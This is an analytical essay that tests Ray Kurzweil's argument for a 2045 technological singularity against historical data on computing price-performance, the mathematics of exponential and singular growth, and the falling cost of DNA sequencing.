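# Exponential growth in computing price-performance and the argument that it leads to a technological singularity

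## The argument in five premises, and the terms it uses

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and computer scientist, argues that information has become about a billion times cheaper since the 1960s and that the price of biological information is falling even faster. He concludes that a technological singularity will follow around 2045. By "singularity" he means technical change so rapid and deep that it breaks with all earlier human history. Other writers have made versions of the argument, but his is the best known, and he has kept to the same dates since 2005.

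The billion comes from a comparison Kurzweil made in *Expect exponential progress*, a 2008 article in The Christian Science Monitor. In 1965 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he studied, had one computer for all its students and faculty, which cost $11 million in 2008 dollars. He estimated that the computer in a mobile phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, a billionfold gain in computing per dollar. He forecast another billionfold gain per dollar over the next 25 years.

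Repeated doubling reaches a billion sooner than most people expect. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, twenty by a little over a million, and thirty by about 1.07 billion. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil contrasts this with thirty ordinary steps, which only take you to thirty. The billionfold gain he describes between 1965 and 2008 works out at one doubling about every seventeen months. He forecast another billionfold gain in 25 years, which would need a faster pace of one doubling every ten months.

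### Measuring the price of computation

Price-performance is the amount of computation per second that a fixed sum of money buys, adjusted for inflation. Kurzweil measures computation in computations per second (cps). The nearest measure for modern chips is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which counts arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part. Analysts adjust for inflation by converting every price into the dollars of one chosen year, called "constant dollars". A machine that sold for $1,000 when prices in general were half what they are now cost $2,000 in today's dollars, so skipping the conversion understates how much cheaper computing has become.

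The doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. It equals the elapsed time divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the total gain. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power, after inflation, as it did when his previous book on the subject came out in 2005. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings in some eighteen years, or one every sixteen months, which is also the rate he gives elsewhere in the book. Over the same period, he writes, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell by about 99.997 percent. A fall of that size leaves 0.003 percent of the old price, which is a reduction of about 33,000-fold, roughly three times the gain in computing.

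Growth on this scale is hard to read on an ordinary chart, where a line that ends at a billion lies flat along the bottom for most of its length and then shoots up. On a logarithmic chart, each step up the vertical axis is a multiplication, usually by ten, so a quantity that doubles at regular intervals traces a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a line that bends upward means the doubling time is shrinking. Kurzweil's chart of the best price-performance of each period from 1939 to 2023 is a roughly straight line that climbs about sixteen powers of ten. A logarithmic chart also makes departures from the trend look small, since a machine three times better or worse than the trend sits only about half a step off the line.

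Moore's law is narrower because it counts transistors and leaves out price. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. More transistors usually mean more computation, but Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, points to other sources of speed, such as pipelining, parallel processing and memory caching. He prefers to track speed per unit of cost because it captures all of them. If a manufacturer doubles both the number of transistors on a chip and the chip's price, Moore's law holds, but the buyer may get no more computation per dollar.

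Kurzweil's price-performance series also covers a longer period than Moore's law. It goes back to the electromechanical equipment of the 1890 United States census, whereas integrated circuits date from about 1958. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest and price-performance to keep improving afterward.

### Exponential, double exponential and singular growth

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, so every doubling takes as long as the last, though in everyday speech "exponential" means little more than "very fast". In double exponential growth the percentage rate also rises exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the last. In 2001 Kurzweil claimed that computing was growing this way. He said that speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and that by 2001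 it was doubling every year. Singular growth, unlike either of these, would reach infinity at a finite date, as a hyperbola does.

All three columns of the table start at 1. The exponential column doubles every year. In the double exponential column, the number of doublings per year doubles, from one in the first year to two in the second and four in the third. In the singular column, the first doubling takes three years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before.

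| After year | Exponential | Double exponential | Singular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 128 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | about 2.1 billion | 6 |
| 6 | 64 | about 9.2 billion billion | infinite |

For most of the six years, the singular column is the slowest of the three, and it overtakes the plain exponential only about five weeks before the end. Its doublings take 3 years, then 1.5, then 0.75 and so on. These times add up to exactly six years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The doublings in the double exponential column also get shorter (twelve months, then about seven, then five, then just under four), but they shrink so slowly that their total grows without limit. By any given date, that quantity has doubled only a finite number of times.

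The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the equations. Write A for the growing quantity and dA/dt for its rate of change. Then:

- dA/dt = kA gives exponential growth;
- dA/dt = A log(A) gives double exponential growth;
- dA/dt = kA^r, with r greater than 1, gives singular growth.

His general test follows the same reasoning as the sums above. If f(A) is the rate of change when the quantity is A, the time it takes to grow from its starting value to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range. If the integral is finite, there is a singularity. For A log(A) the integral is infinite, so there is no singularity. Ord thinks modellers tend to miss this case because economists usually work with the power-law equation, the last in the list, where all growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity.

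Neither an exponential nor a double exponential becomes infinite at any point. Kurzweil agrees, writing in the 2001 essay that mathematically "there is no discontinuity, no rupture, and the growth rates remain finite". In 2024 he repeats that exponential growth does not imply infinity, and calls "singularity" a metaphor for a change too radical for people to comprehend with their present intelligence. However, *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* lists him among those who think innovation is heading for a singularity in the mathematical sense.

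An exponential curve has no special bend either. On an ordinary chart it seems to turn upward near the right-hand edge, and if you extend the chart by ten years, the turn moves ten years to the right. Kurzweil describes the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth, but adds that it looks that way from the limited viewpoint of present-day humans.

### Where the word comes from

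Writers still use the word "singularity" in several incompatible senses. It entered the discussion through the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary *John von Neumann* (1958), which recalled a conversation between the two men about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, and it doesn't mention intelligent machines. The statistician I. J. Good wrote about those in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge combined the two ideas in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He considered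 the creation of superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil's 2001 essay shifted the emphasis to the pace of change, which would amount to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) set the date at 2045. The 2024 sequel keeps that date and describes the event as a merger, in which people connect their brains to AI and extend their minds many millions of times over.

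### The five premises

Kurzweil's argument consists of five separate claims, though he presents them as one continuous story. A reader can accept all his price charts and still reject his conclusion, because no price chart can show that cheap computation produces intelligence.

1. Computation has become exponentially cheaper through several successive technologies. Kurzweil counts five: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each one followed an S-curve, growth that starts exponentially and levels off at a limit, and each time another took over. Engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes, for example, until they could make them no smaller and still hold the vacuum. Transistors carried on from there.

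2. Other information technologies, those of biology included, follow the same pattern. Kurzweil calls the pattern the law of accelerating returns: information technologies improve exponentially because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. He applies it to computer memory, communications, brain scanning and the sequencing of DNA. His favourite case is the Human Genome Project, which had collected only 1 percent of the genome halfway through its schedule. The data were doubling every year, and seven more doublings of 1 percent make more than 100. Biology also has a second part in the argument, since he expects scans of the brain to supply the design for intelligent software.

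3. The trend will last for decades more. After flat chips Kurzweil expects a sixth technology, circuits built in three dimensions. He knows the standard objection, that exponential growth stops when resources run out, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat. His answer is that technology feeds on its own accumulated tools and on human ingenuity, which he considers close to unlimited. Matter and energy do set a final limit on computation, but by his reckoning not in this century.

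4. Cheap enough computation brings machines of human and then greater intelligence. Kurzweil does not think that hardware will do this alone. In a passage of the 2005 book that appears in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his reasoning by a group that studies AI forecasts, he calls hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and expects the software to come from the study of the brain. His date is 2029, and he first gave it in 1999. By then a machine should pass the Turing test, which means holding a conversation in text that nobody can tell from a human's. Machines would soon go further, he argues, because they run faster than neurons and can copy a skill from one to another in seconds. Vinge also based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of hardware.

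5. Such machines speed up technology until change becomes a rupture. Kurzweil asks the reader to imagine a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster. For them a year would be like a millennium, and among the first things they would invent are ways to become more intelligent still. This is close to Good's intelligence explosion, except that Kurzweil expects humans to take part in it, with machine intelligence added to their own brains.

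Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, comes from a hardware calculation that AI Impacts set out step by step. He estimates the capacity of all living human brains combined at about 10²⁶ cps. He projects that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶ cps, matching humanity's total. He does not call that the singularity, because he thinks the expansion of intelligence will not yet be profound enough. By the mid-2040s he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ cps. He places the singularity at that point, when a trillion dollars would buy 10³⁵ cps, a billion times the capacity of all living human brains combined.

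## How far the price of computation has fallen

The first of the five premises concerns prices, and good records exist to check it against. Kurzweil arrived at his figure of a billionfold gain since the 1960s in stages. Kurzweil (2006) told an audience that price-performance had doubled 24 times since he came to MIT, counting only instructions per second. That is a gain of about 17 million times. Kurzweil (2007) compared a mobile phone with an $11 million computer of 1967 and said the phone was about a thousand times as powerful. In his 2008 article in The Christian Science Monitor, he changed the base year to 1965 and added that the phone's computer was a million times cheaper, which brought the combined gain to a billion. He repeated the figure to the Computer History Museum in 2009, identifying the old machine as an IBM 7094 and pricing it at "tens of millions of dollars".

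### The IBM 7094 and the notebook

The IBM 7094 of 1967 ran at 0.25 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and cost about $11 million in 2003 dollars. A notebook computer of 2003 ran at 1,000 MIPS and cost $2,000. One dollar bought 0.023 instructions per second in 1967 and 500,000 in 2003, about 22 million times as many. Computing power per dollar thus doubled 24.4 times in 36 years, or about once every eighteen months.

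A billionfold gain takes just under thirty doublings, or 44 to 45 years at eighteen months each. At the pace of this example, that gain would come in 2011 or 2012. By 2008, when Kurzweil put the billion in print, the gain would be only about 200 million. The difference comes from the phone comparison, which implies a price of a millionth of $11 million, or $11. That might have bought the processor in a 2008 phone but not the whole phone, whereas the notebook's $2,000 also covered a screen, a keyboard and a disk.

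Kurzweil's claim of a billionfold gain was a few years early when he made it, but it is now an understatement. Even if the doubling time had lengthened to two and a half years immediately after 2003, a slower pace than any of the long series below shows for the decades since 1960, a dollar would have bought a billion times as much computation by about 2017 as it did in 1967. If Kurzweil is right that price-performance rose 11,200-fold after 2005, the total gain since the 1960s is several hundred billionfold.

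### A century of machines

Two machines are too few to show a trend. Kurzweil's early chart had 49, and he has kept adding to it. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), a blog post, reprints an updated version in which each dot is the best price-performance of its day. The 2024 chart starts in 1939 because Kurzweil wanted to compare only programmable computers, though he adds that rough figures for older electromechanical devices extend the trend back to at least the 1880s. According to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay on how his forecasts have fared, the book's list of record-holders runs from Konrad Zuse's Z2 of 1939 to Google's TPU v5e of 2023. Kurzweil's newest figure, from a talk in Barcelona in March 2025, is a 75-quadrillionfold gain since 1939, according to the machine transcript on the web page *Ray Kurzweil* (2025). That is 56 doublings in 86 years, again about one every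 eighteen months.

Other researchers have defined what a buyer gets differently. In his Turing Award lecture, *What Next*, the Microsoft database researcher Jim Gray (1999) multiplied operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, then divided by the price of the whole system over three years. He saw three growth curves, with price-performance doubling every seven years from 1890 to 1960, before transistors; every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, with discrete electronics; and every year from 1985, with large integrated circuits. In *ROBOT*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) measured MIPS per $1,000 of computer. He reports a thousandfold gain over calculation by hand between 1900 and 1940, and a further millionfold gain between 1940 and 1980, or one doubling every two years.

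The economist William Nordhaus took the most care over definitions. He priced a standardised operation so that he could compare machines of very different designs, and he expressed the price in both constant dollars and labour. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), he found that performance by either measure had improved by a factor of one trillion to five trillion since 1900. Kurzweil's round figure in the 2009 interview, a trillionfold improvement in a century, is at the bottom of that range.

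These series agree fairly well for the decades after the Second World War. Gray's two later periods average a doubling about every twenty months, close to the figure from Nordhaus's data. Gray lists Moravec among his sources, so the agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears. People who quote Gray's yearly doubling also tend to leave out that, for the large systems he worked on, he attributes it to hardware improving 60 percent a year and software improving 40 percent. At that rate, hardware alone doubles in about eighteen months.

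The estimates diverge for the years before the Second World War. Moravec's figures show a thousandfold gain between 1900 and 1940, while Gray's seven-year doubling time implies a gain of about fiftyfold. Nordhaus thinks efficiency improved perhaps tenfold in the whole century before the war, then accelerated sharply around the war. Kurzweil, however, told the Computer History Museum that the trend had been smooth for 110 years, through the Depression and both world wars. If Nordhaus is right, the smooth trend began only around 1940, after a long period of slow improvement in mechanical calculators, and the claim that exponential growth is older than electronic computing has very little support.

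### What "53 percent a year" means

Nordhaus later extended his series in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* (2017), which reports that the cost of a standard computation fell at an average rate of 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014. Taken literally, that means each year's cost was 47 percent of the year before. But economists often state rates in logarithms, where a rate of 0.53 means that the natural logarithm of the cost falls by 0.53 a year. A writer might also loosely describe a 53 percent yearly rise in computation per dollar as a fall in cost. Over 74 years, these three readings give very different total declines.

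| Reading of "53 percent a year" | Yearly fall in cost | Doubling time | Total gain, 1940 to 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost falls by 53 percent | 53 percent | 11 months | about 10²⁴ |
| Logarithm of cost falls by 0.53 | 41 percent | 16 months | about 10¹⁷ |
| Computation per dollar rises by 53 percent | 35 percent | 20 months | about 5 × 10¹³ |

The literal and logarithmic readings differ by seven orders of magnitude, and neither can be right. Nordhaus's own chart plots everything since 1850 on a vertical axis that covers sixteen powers of ten. A gain of 10²⁴ would far exceed that range, and even 10¹⁷ would slightly exceed it. A gain of about 10¹⁴ would fit.

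His earlier paper supports the same reading. It reports that performance grew about 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001. Compounded annually, that multiplies performance by about 400 billion, and the modest improvement before 1940 brings the total since 1900 to the trillions he states. If the 55 percent were a logarithmic rate, performance would have multiplied by some 370 trillion from 1940 to 2001 alone. So the 53 percent is almost certainly annual growth in computation per dollar, which means the cost of computation fell by about 35 percent a year.

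In his 2025 talk, Kurzweil gives a 50 percent annual deflation rate for information technology, which is faster than his own figure for the total gain implies. Prices that halved every year would have multiplied price-performance by about 10²⁶ since 1939. His figure is a 75-quadrillion-fold gain, a little under 10¹⁷, which corresponds to prices falling about 36 percent a year. In the 2009 interview, he said that computers were doubling in power for the same cost in less than a year, and had been for 110 years. Earlier in that interview, he had claimed a trillionfold gain over a century, which is one doubling every two and a half years.

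### Whether the curve is exponential at all

In 2003 the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi objected that the data on computing are not exponential. Kurzweil rejected this in a published reply and pointed to comparisons like the one between the IBM 7094 and the notebook. Such comparisons are good evidence that computing has become enormously cheaper, but they can't show that it did so exponentially, because two points give only an average rate. The two machines would still be 24 doublings apart if price-performance had stayed flat until 1990 and then jumped.

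The long series support Tuomi if "exponential" is taken strictly to mean growth at a constant rate. Gray needed three separate rates to describe his series, Moravec headed his chart "Faster than exponential growth in computing power", and Nordhaus's series has a break in the 1940s. Kurzweil does not really dispute this, since he has claimed double exponential growth himself. In the 2007 talk he adds that pressure for new research builds up as each technology nears the end of its S-curve, so there should be some unevenness when one technology replaces another.

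The acceleration has stopped, however. In 2001 Kurzweil put the doubling time at one year, and a double exponential would have brought it well below that by now. Instead it has lengthened to sixteen months in his 2024 book, only two months shorter than the average for his whole series since 1939. On a logarithmic scale, his latest chart is a roughly straight line over that period.

Premise 1 requires only that price-performance keep multiplying each decade, through changes of technology, even if the growth doesn't accelerate. Even at one doubling every two and a half years, price-performance grows by a factor of 256 in twenty years.

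### The pace for AI chips

Most AI computation now runs on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips that do many calculations at once. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimated how much performance the average dollar spent on these chips buys. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the total computing performance of the chips sold, covering 24 models, by what buyers had spent on them in constant 2025 dollars. Models that sold more therefore counted for more. An exponential fitted to the twelve quarters shows performance per dollar growing 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent), or doubling every 1.7 years.

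Growth was uneven. From 2023 to the middle of 2024, price-performance rose only 6 percent a year, while buyers spent most of their money on Nvidia's H100 and the similar H200. Then Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over, and price-performance roughly doubled within a year. From the first quarter to the last, it rose about 2.5-fold, which is closer to 40 percent a year than to the fitted 49 percent. The fitted rate is higher because the early quarters were flat and the late ones steep. Three years of data with one big change of chip generation are weak evidence for a trend, so the wide interval is appropriate.

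A longer comparison by Epoch gives the same result. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much, after inflation, as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold, or 49 percent a year over nine years. Progress was slower across a broader set of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, whose arithmetic speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. The doubling time was 2.1 years for the GPUs that AI researchers typically used and three years for the top GPUs of each period.

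| Series | What it measures | Period | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | MIPS per $1,000 | 1940–1980 | 2.0 |
| Nordhaus | a standardised operation | 1940–2014 | 1.6 |
| Gray | operations times bits, whole system | 1955–1985 | 2.3 |
| Gray | operations times bits, whole system | from 1985 | 1.0 |
| Kurzweil | best machine of its day | 2005–2023 | 1.3 |
| 470 GPU models | 32-bit arithmetic | 2006–2021 | 2.5 |
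| Epoch AI | average dollar spent on AI chips | 2023–2025 | 1.7 |

Small differences between these doubling times compound into large ones over time. Over eighteen years, Kurzweil's rate produces his 11,200-fold gain. Epoch's doubling time of 1.7 years, had it held for that long, would produce a gain of about 1,500-fold, and a doubling time of two and a half years would produce about 150-fold. These rates all describe computing in roughly the same era, so the choice of measure changes the estimated gain by a factor of seventy or more.

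### What changes the answer

Numerical precision accounts for some of that. A computer can store a number in 32 bits, which gives about seven decimal digits, or in 16, 8 or even 4 bits, which are less precise but let the chip work faster. AI software still works with less precise numbers, and chipmakers have added special circuits for them. The series in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), like the study of 470 models, counts only 32-bit arithmetic and so misses much of what AI buyers pay for. Counting every operation equally would instead overstate progress, because a chip that did twice as many operations on numbers half as wide would appear to have doubled its performance. Epoch, like Gray in 1999, multiplies operations per second by the width of the numbers, so its measure would not change in this case.

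Kurzweil also tracks the best machine, whereas Epoch tracks what the average dollar buys, and the two can move differently over short periods. The best value in Epoch's data is Google's TPU v6e, at about 2.5 times the average for the end of 2025. It was already on sale within Google's supply chain in the third quarter of 2024, and nothing overtook it in the next five quarters, so a chart of records would be flat for that period. Meanwhile, the computation bought by the average dollar rose from about what an H100 offers per dollar to more than twice that. At other times, the records improve faster than the average. Because a record can never fall, a chart of records hides any period in which the typical buyer gets a worse deal.

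The price of that record-holder is an estimate. Google and Amazon did not sell their chips to outsiders in these years, so Epoch uses what the two companies paid their manufacturing partners. Nvidia's prices, by contrast, include its high profit margin. Epoch acknowledges that this difference favors the Google and Amazon chips. The last machine on Kurzweil's list is also a Google chip, so his figure for 2023 must depend on a similar judgement about price.

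All of these modern figures use peak speed, the maximum on the chip's specification sheet. Actual speed depends on the software, on how fast data can reach the processor from memory, and on the network that connects the chips. Epoch warns that delivered performance per dollar can differ substantially from the figure based on peak speed. If the gap stayed constant, the trend would be the same. If memory and networks improve more slowly than arithmetic, the peak figures will overstate the gain in useful work, and by more each year.

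Rental prices are closer than purchase prices to what a user pays for a finished computation. In the *Singularity is Near Prologue*, Kurzweil recalls using an IBM 360 Model 91 in 1968, then the most powerful computer in New England, which ran at one MIPS and rented for $1,000 an hour. The $2,000 notebook of 2003, if run continuously for three years, costs under eight cents an hour for 1,000 MIPS. That makes each instruction about 13 million times cheaper, before adjusting for inflation. Comparing purchase prices gave a similar figure, 22 million. However, the 1968 renter paid only for the hours he used. If the notebook is used only on ordinary working days, or about 6,000 hours over three years, the advantage shrinks to three million.

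Electricity, cooling and the building are missing from the purchase-price series. A chip that draws one kilowatt continuously for four years uses about 35,000 kilowatt-hours. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that adds $3,500 to the $26,000 that Epoch uses as the 2025 price of an H100. This correction is modest for now, but it will grow relative to the hardware price if that price keeps falling faster than the energy needed for each operation.

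### Where computing has become dearer

The average price of computation can fall while the prices of individual chips rise. A top chip costs far more than it used to, as the comparison of the P100 with the GB300 shows, and a buyer who can afford only one small chip gains little from better value that is available only at tens of thousands of dollars. Buyers who stayed with the same chip also gained little. In Epoch's model, the price of the H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 and then $26,000. After inflation, its buyers got 25 percent more computation per dollar over nearly three years, while the average buyer got 150 percent more, mostly by moving to newer models.

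Export controls undid several years of price decline for buyers of Nvidia's H20 chip, at least in terms of peak performance. Nvidia slowed the chip down to comply with the American rules and sold it in China. It offers less than a third of the H100's peak performance per dollar, and half of what the A100, an older Nvidia chip, offered in early 2023. Epoch's quarterly figures add up to more than $18 billion in H20 spending from 2024 to 2025.

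Summing Epoch's chip-by-chip table shows that average performance per dollar also fell about 5 percent between the first and second quarters of 2023, when spending shifted toward H100s from a mix that included better-value chips. In the same table, quarterly spending on AI computing rose sixteenfold between early 2023 and late 2025, from under $4 billion to about $60 billion, while each dollar bought 2.5 times as much performance. Buyers therefore acquired about forty times as much computing performance per quarter, mostly because they spent more.

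Epoch's figures stop at the end of 2025, and they would be slow to reflect a shortage anyway. Epoch uses a single purchase price for every chip except the H100 and H200, so it misses later discounts and surcharges on the others. It also counts only the price of the accelerator card or module, not the rest of the server. A shortage of memory chips like that of 2026 can therefore raise the price of a complete machine without changing the series. The hourly rent for a GPU bought years ago can also rise without changing it. At Epoch's growth rate, a 50 percent rise in the price of computing would cancel about one year of progress, and a doubling would cancel 1.7 years. A setback of that size would barely show on a chart that starts in 1939, but it could matter a good deal to someone who expects human-level machines in 2029.

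## The falling cost of reading and writing DNA

Premise 2 extends the pattern of falling prices from computers to other information technologies, and DNA sequencing is its strongest example. Kurzweil also claims, more strongly, that biological information gets cheaper even faster than computation. That was true for about four years, from late 2007 to late 2011, and again for a few months in 2015. Before late 2007, sequencing and computing improved at about the same pace, and since late 2015 sequencing has improved more slowly.

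### How machines read DNA

A DNA molecule is a long chain of four kinds of chemical units called bases, abbreviated A, C, G and T. Sequencing means finding their order. One copy of the human genome has about three billion bases, too many for the usual machines to read from end to end. Laboratories therefore break the DNA into short pieces and read each piece, and a computer fits the results, called reads, back together. Because reads contain errors and overlap at random, laboratories read the whole genome several times. At "30x coverage", the machine has read each base thirty times on average.

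Until 2007 the large American centres sequenced DNA with a method named after the British biochemist Frederick Sanger. Technicians copy a DNA fragment many times in a mixture that includes some altered bases. Copying stops wherever an altered base joins the chain, so the mixture ends up containing copies of every length, each with a coloured label that identifies its last base. An electric field pulls the copies through a hair-thin tube, shortest first, and a detector reads the colours in order. Each run of a tube gives one read of 500 to 600 bases, so sequencing twice as much DNA takes twice as many runs.

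The machines that the centres adopted around January 2008 read millions of fragments at once. *The $100 genome* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2023) describes the usual design, in which the fragments sit on a glass surface called a flow cell. Coloured tags attach to the bases, a laser lights up the tags, and a camera records the colours. The machine repeats this for each position along the fragments. One round of chemicals serves every fragment on the glass, so packing more fragments onto it lowers the cost per base.

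The new reads were much shorter, at 75 to 150 bases, and short reads are hard to put in order without a guide. The Human Genome Project, the international effort that finished its sequence in 2003, had already supplied one, the reference genome. In *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, a history of the best-known price series in genomics, Kris Wetterstrand and Jonathan LoTempio call the $1,000 genome "really the $1000 alignment", because laboratories match the reads to the reference instead of assembling a genome from scratch. Part of the saving after 2008 thus came from reusing the reference genome, which had been expensive to produce.

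### Twenty years of costs

The series comes from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which collected costs from the sequencing centres it funded between 2001 and 2022. The costs include labour, chemicals, overheads and machines, with the price of each machine spread over three years. They exclude quality control, the development of new methods and most of the data analysis. NHGRI estimated the cost per genome by multiplying the cost of a million raw bases by the size of the genome and by the coverage needed. For much of the 2000s, the centres mainly sequenced species other than humans.

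The series begins at $95 million in September 2001. Popular accounts often start from the $2.7 billion that the United States spent on the Human Genome Project, which also paid for mapping, new technology and the genomes of other organisms. NHGRI puts the cost of producing the first human sequence at between $500 million and $1 billion. For the last entry, May 2022, the table below uses the $525 that Komadina reports in *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*.

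| Period | Cost per genome | Halving time, sequencing | Doubling time, computing per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2001 – Oct 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 20 months | about 20 months |
| Oct 2007 – Oct 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 5 months | 16 to 30 months |
| Oct 2011 – April 2015 | $7,743 to $4,211 | 48 months | 16 to 30 months |
| April – Oct 2015 | $4,211 to $1,245 | 3 months | 16 to 30 months |
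| Oct 2015 – May 2022 | $1,245 to $525 | 63 months | 16 to 30 months |

The computing figures are averages over longer periods. The first is Nordhaus's, for 1940 to 2014. In the other rows, 16 months is Kurzweil's rate since 2005 and 30 months is the rate for the 470 GPU models. The computing prices are in constant dollars, but the sequencing costs are not, as Our World in Data notes in *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023). Adjusting the sequencing costs for inflation of 3 percent a year would shorten the first halving time in the table from 20 months to 18, and the last from 63 months to about 52. Even then, sequencing costs after 2015 would have fallen much more slowly than computing prices.

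During the years of steep decline, the cost of sequencing a genome fell more than 900-fold. The cost of a raw base fell about 4,500-fold, but short reads required 30x coverage instead of the 6x required for Sanger reads, so each genome took five times as many bases. The decline then nearly stopped. Grant reported in *Price Drop for Sequencing Slows* that sequencing even became more expensive between April and October 2012, when NHGRI's cost per genome rose 12 percent. Costs dropped suddenly in 2015 because of Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, which used largely the same chemistry but ran many instruments in parallel.

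Over the whole period, the cost fell about 180,000-fold, or by half every 14 months. That average is faster than most of the computing series, but more than half of the halvings came in the four steep years. From October 2011 to May 2022, the cost halved every 33 months, or about every 30 after adjusting for inflation, which matches the slowest of the computing series. Kurzweil's comparison, which starts in 2005 and shows sequencing getting cheaper faster than computing, is reasonable, but starting in 2012 would give the opposite result on his own figures for computing.

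Rob Carlson, an analyst who has tracked biotechnology since the early 2000s, attributes the steep years to competition among sequencing firms. In a 2013 post on his blog Synthesis (on the same page as *On DNA and Transistors*), he wrote that Intel planned its progress years ahead because it had to finance factories that cost billions of dollars. Developing a sequencing machine took only about $100 million, so many firms could try, and prices collapsed as they competed with different technologies. He added that not much should be made of the slowdown of the previous two years, but it lasted until 2015, when prices resumed their fall.

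Less competition may also explain the slowdown. According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, Illumina's machines quickly dominated production at the centres, and at the start of 2013 NHGRI stopped collecting figures for the two rival types. If competition had been pushing prices down, they should have fallen more slowly once one supplier dominated. The timing fits, but the slowdown could also have happened because engineers had already made the easiest improvements.

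### What a genome costs in 2025 and 2026

NHGRI's series stops in 2022. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that another single curve will replace it, because laboratories now combine several kinds of data. Newer figures come from companies, laboratories and individual researchers, who do not all count the same things.

Manufacturers quote the lowest prices. Around the end of 2022, Illumina promised a $200 genome and its rival Ultima a $100 one. In October 2026, Ultima Genomics (2026) announced chemicals and other supplies that "enable a $60 human genome" at 30x coverage. By Ultima's own claims, the price fell from $100 to $60 in nearly four years, a halving time of about five years. Computation per dollar on AI chips doubled about three times as fast over much of the same period.

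The company does not say whether the $60 includes labour or the machine. In February, Ultima Genomics (2026) had priced its fastest model at $1.25 million, with a capacity of more than 60,000 genomes a year. Spread over three years, that price adds about $7 to each genome at full capacity, or more than $400 at a laboratory that sequences 1,000 genomes a year.

Illumina (2026) set a list price of $395, including supplies and analysis, for a genome that covers regions ordinary short reads miss. PacBio, whose machines produce much longer reads, offered genomes at about $300 each in October 2025, as Albert Vilella (2025) reports in *Everything you need to know from ASHG25*. That price was for 20x coverage, and buyers had to take a bundle of 384 genomes for about $115,000.

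Prices that laboratories charge each other are closer to what researchers pay. In its undated *Bio-Tech update*, the University of Wisconsin–Madison lists $2,050 for 1.25 billion pairs of 150-base reads from a recent Illumina machine. That is enough for about four genomes at 30x, so each costs about $490, excluding sample preparation. According to *Sequencing Costs* (2025), a researcher's guide, most of the newest machines can achieve $3 per billion bases, or about $270 per genome.

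Whether sequencing has caught up with computing since 2022 depends on which figures one compares. A drop from NHGRI's $525 to Ultima's $60 implies a halving every 17 months, about the pace of computing, but this compares a laboratory's full production cost with a manufacturer's claim. A drop from $525 to the $270 estimate implies a halving in just under three and a half years, and the $490 price implies almost no change.

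Patients may notice little of the fall in sequencing costs. The Genetic Literacy Project says that interpreting a patient's genome and counselling them about it often cost several thousand dollars, which insurers don't always pay. Those costs would remain even if sequencing were free.

### The forecast of a $32,000 genome

*The Other Exponentials*, published in MIT Technology Review in November 2004, forecast the cost of sequencing a human genome in 2020. Sequencing one base pair cost $10 in 1990, and the article expected the price to reach one cent by 2005, a thousandfold fall in fifteen years, or a halving every eighteen months. Another thousandfold fall by 2020 would cut the cost of sequencing the 3.2 billion base pairs of a human genome from $32 million to $32,000.

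The actual cost at the end of 2020 was about $700, roughly 1/46 of the predicted $32,000. NHGRI's estimate had fallen below $32,000 in April 2010, ten years early. Part of the error came from the starting figure of $32 million, since NHGRI put the cost in October 2005 at $13.8 million. With that figure, the same method would have predicted about $13,800 for 2020, still about 20 times the actual cost. The rest of the error came from assuming a constant rate of decline when a new kind of machine was about to replace the old one.

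A forecaster who made the same assumption in October 2011 would have made a much larger error in the opposite direction. Costs had been halving every five months, and if that had continued until May 2022, sequencing a genome would have cost a small fraction of a cent.

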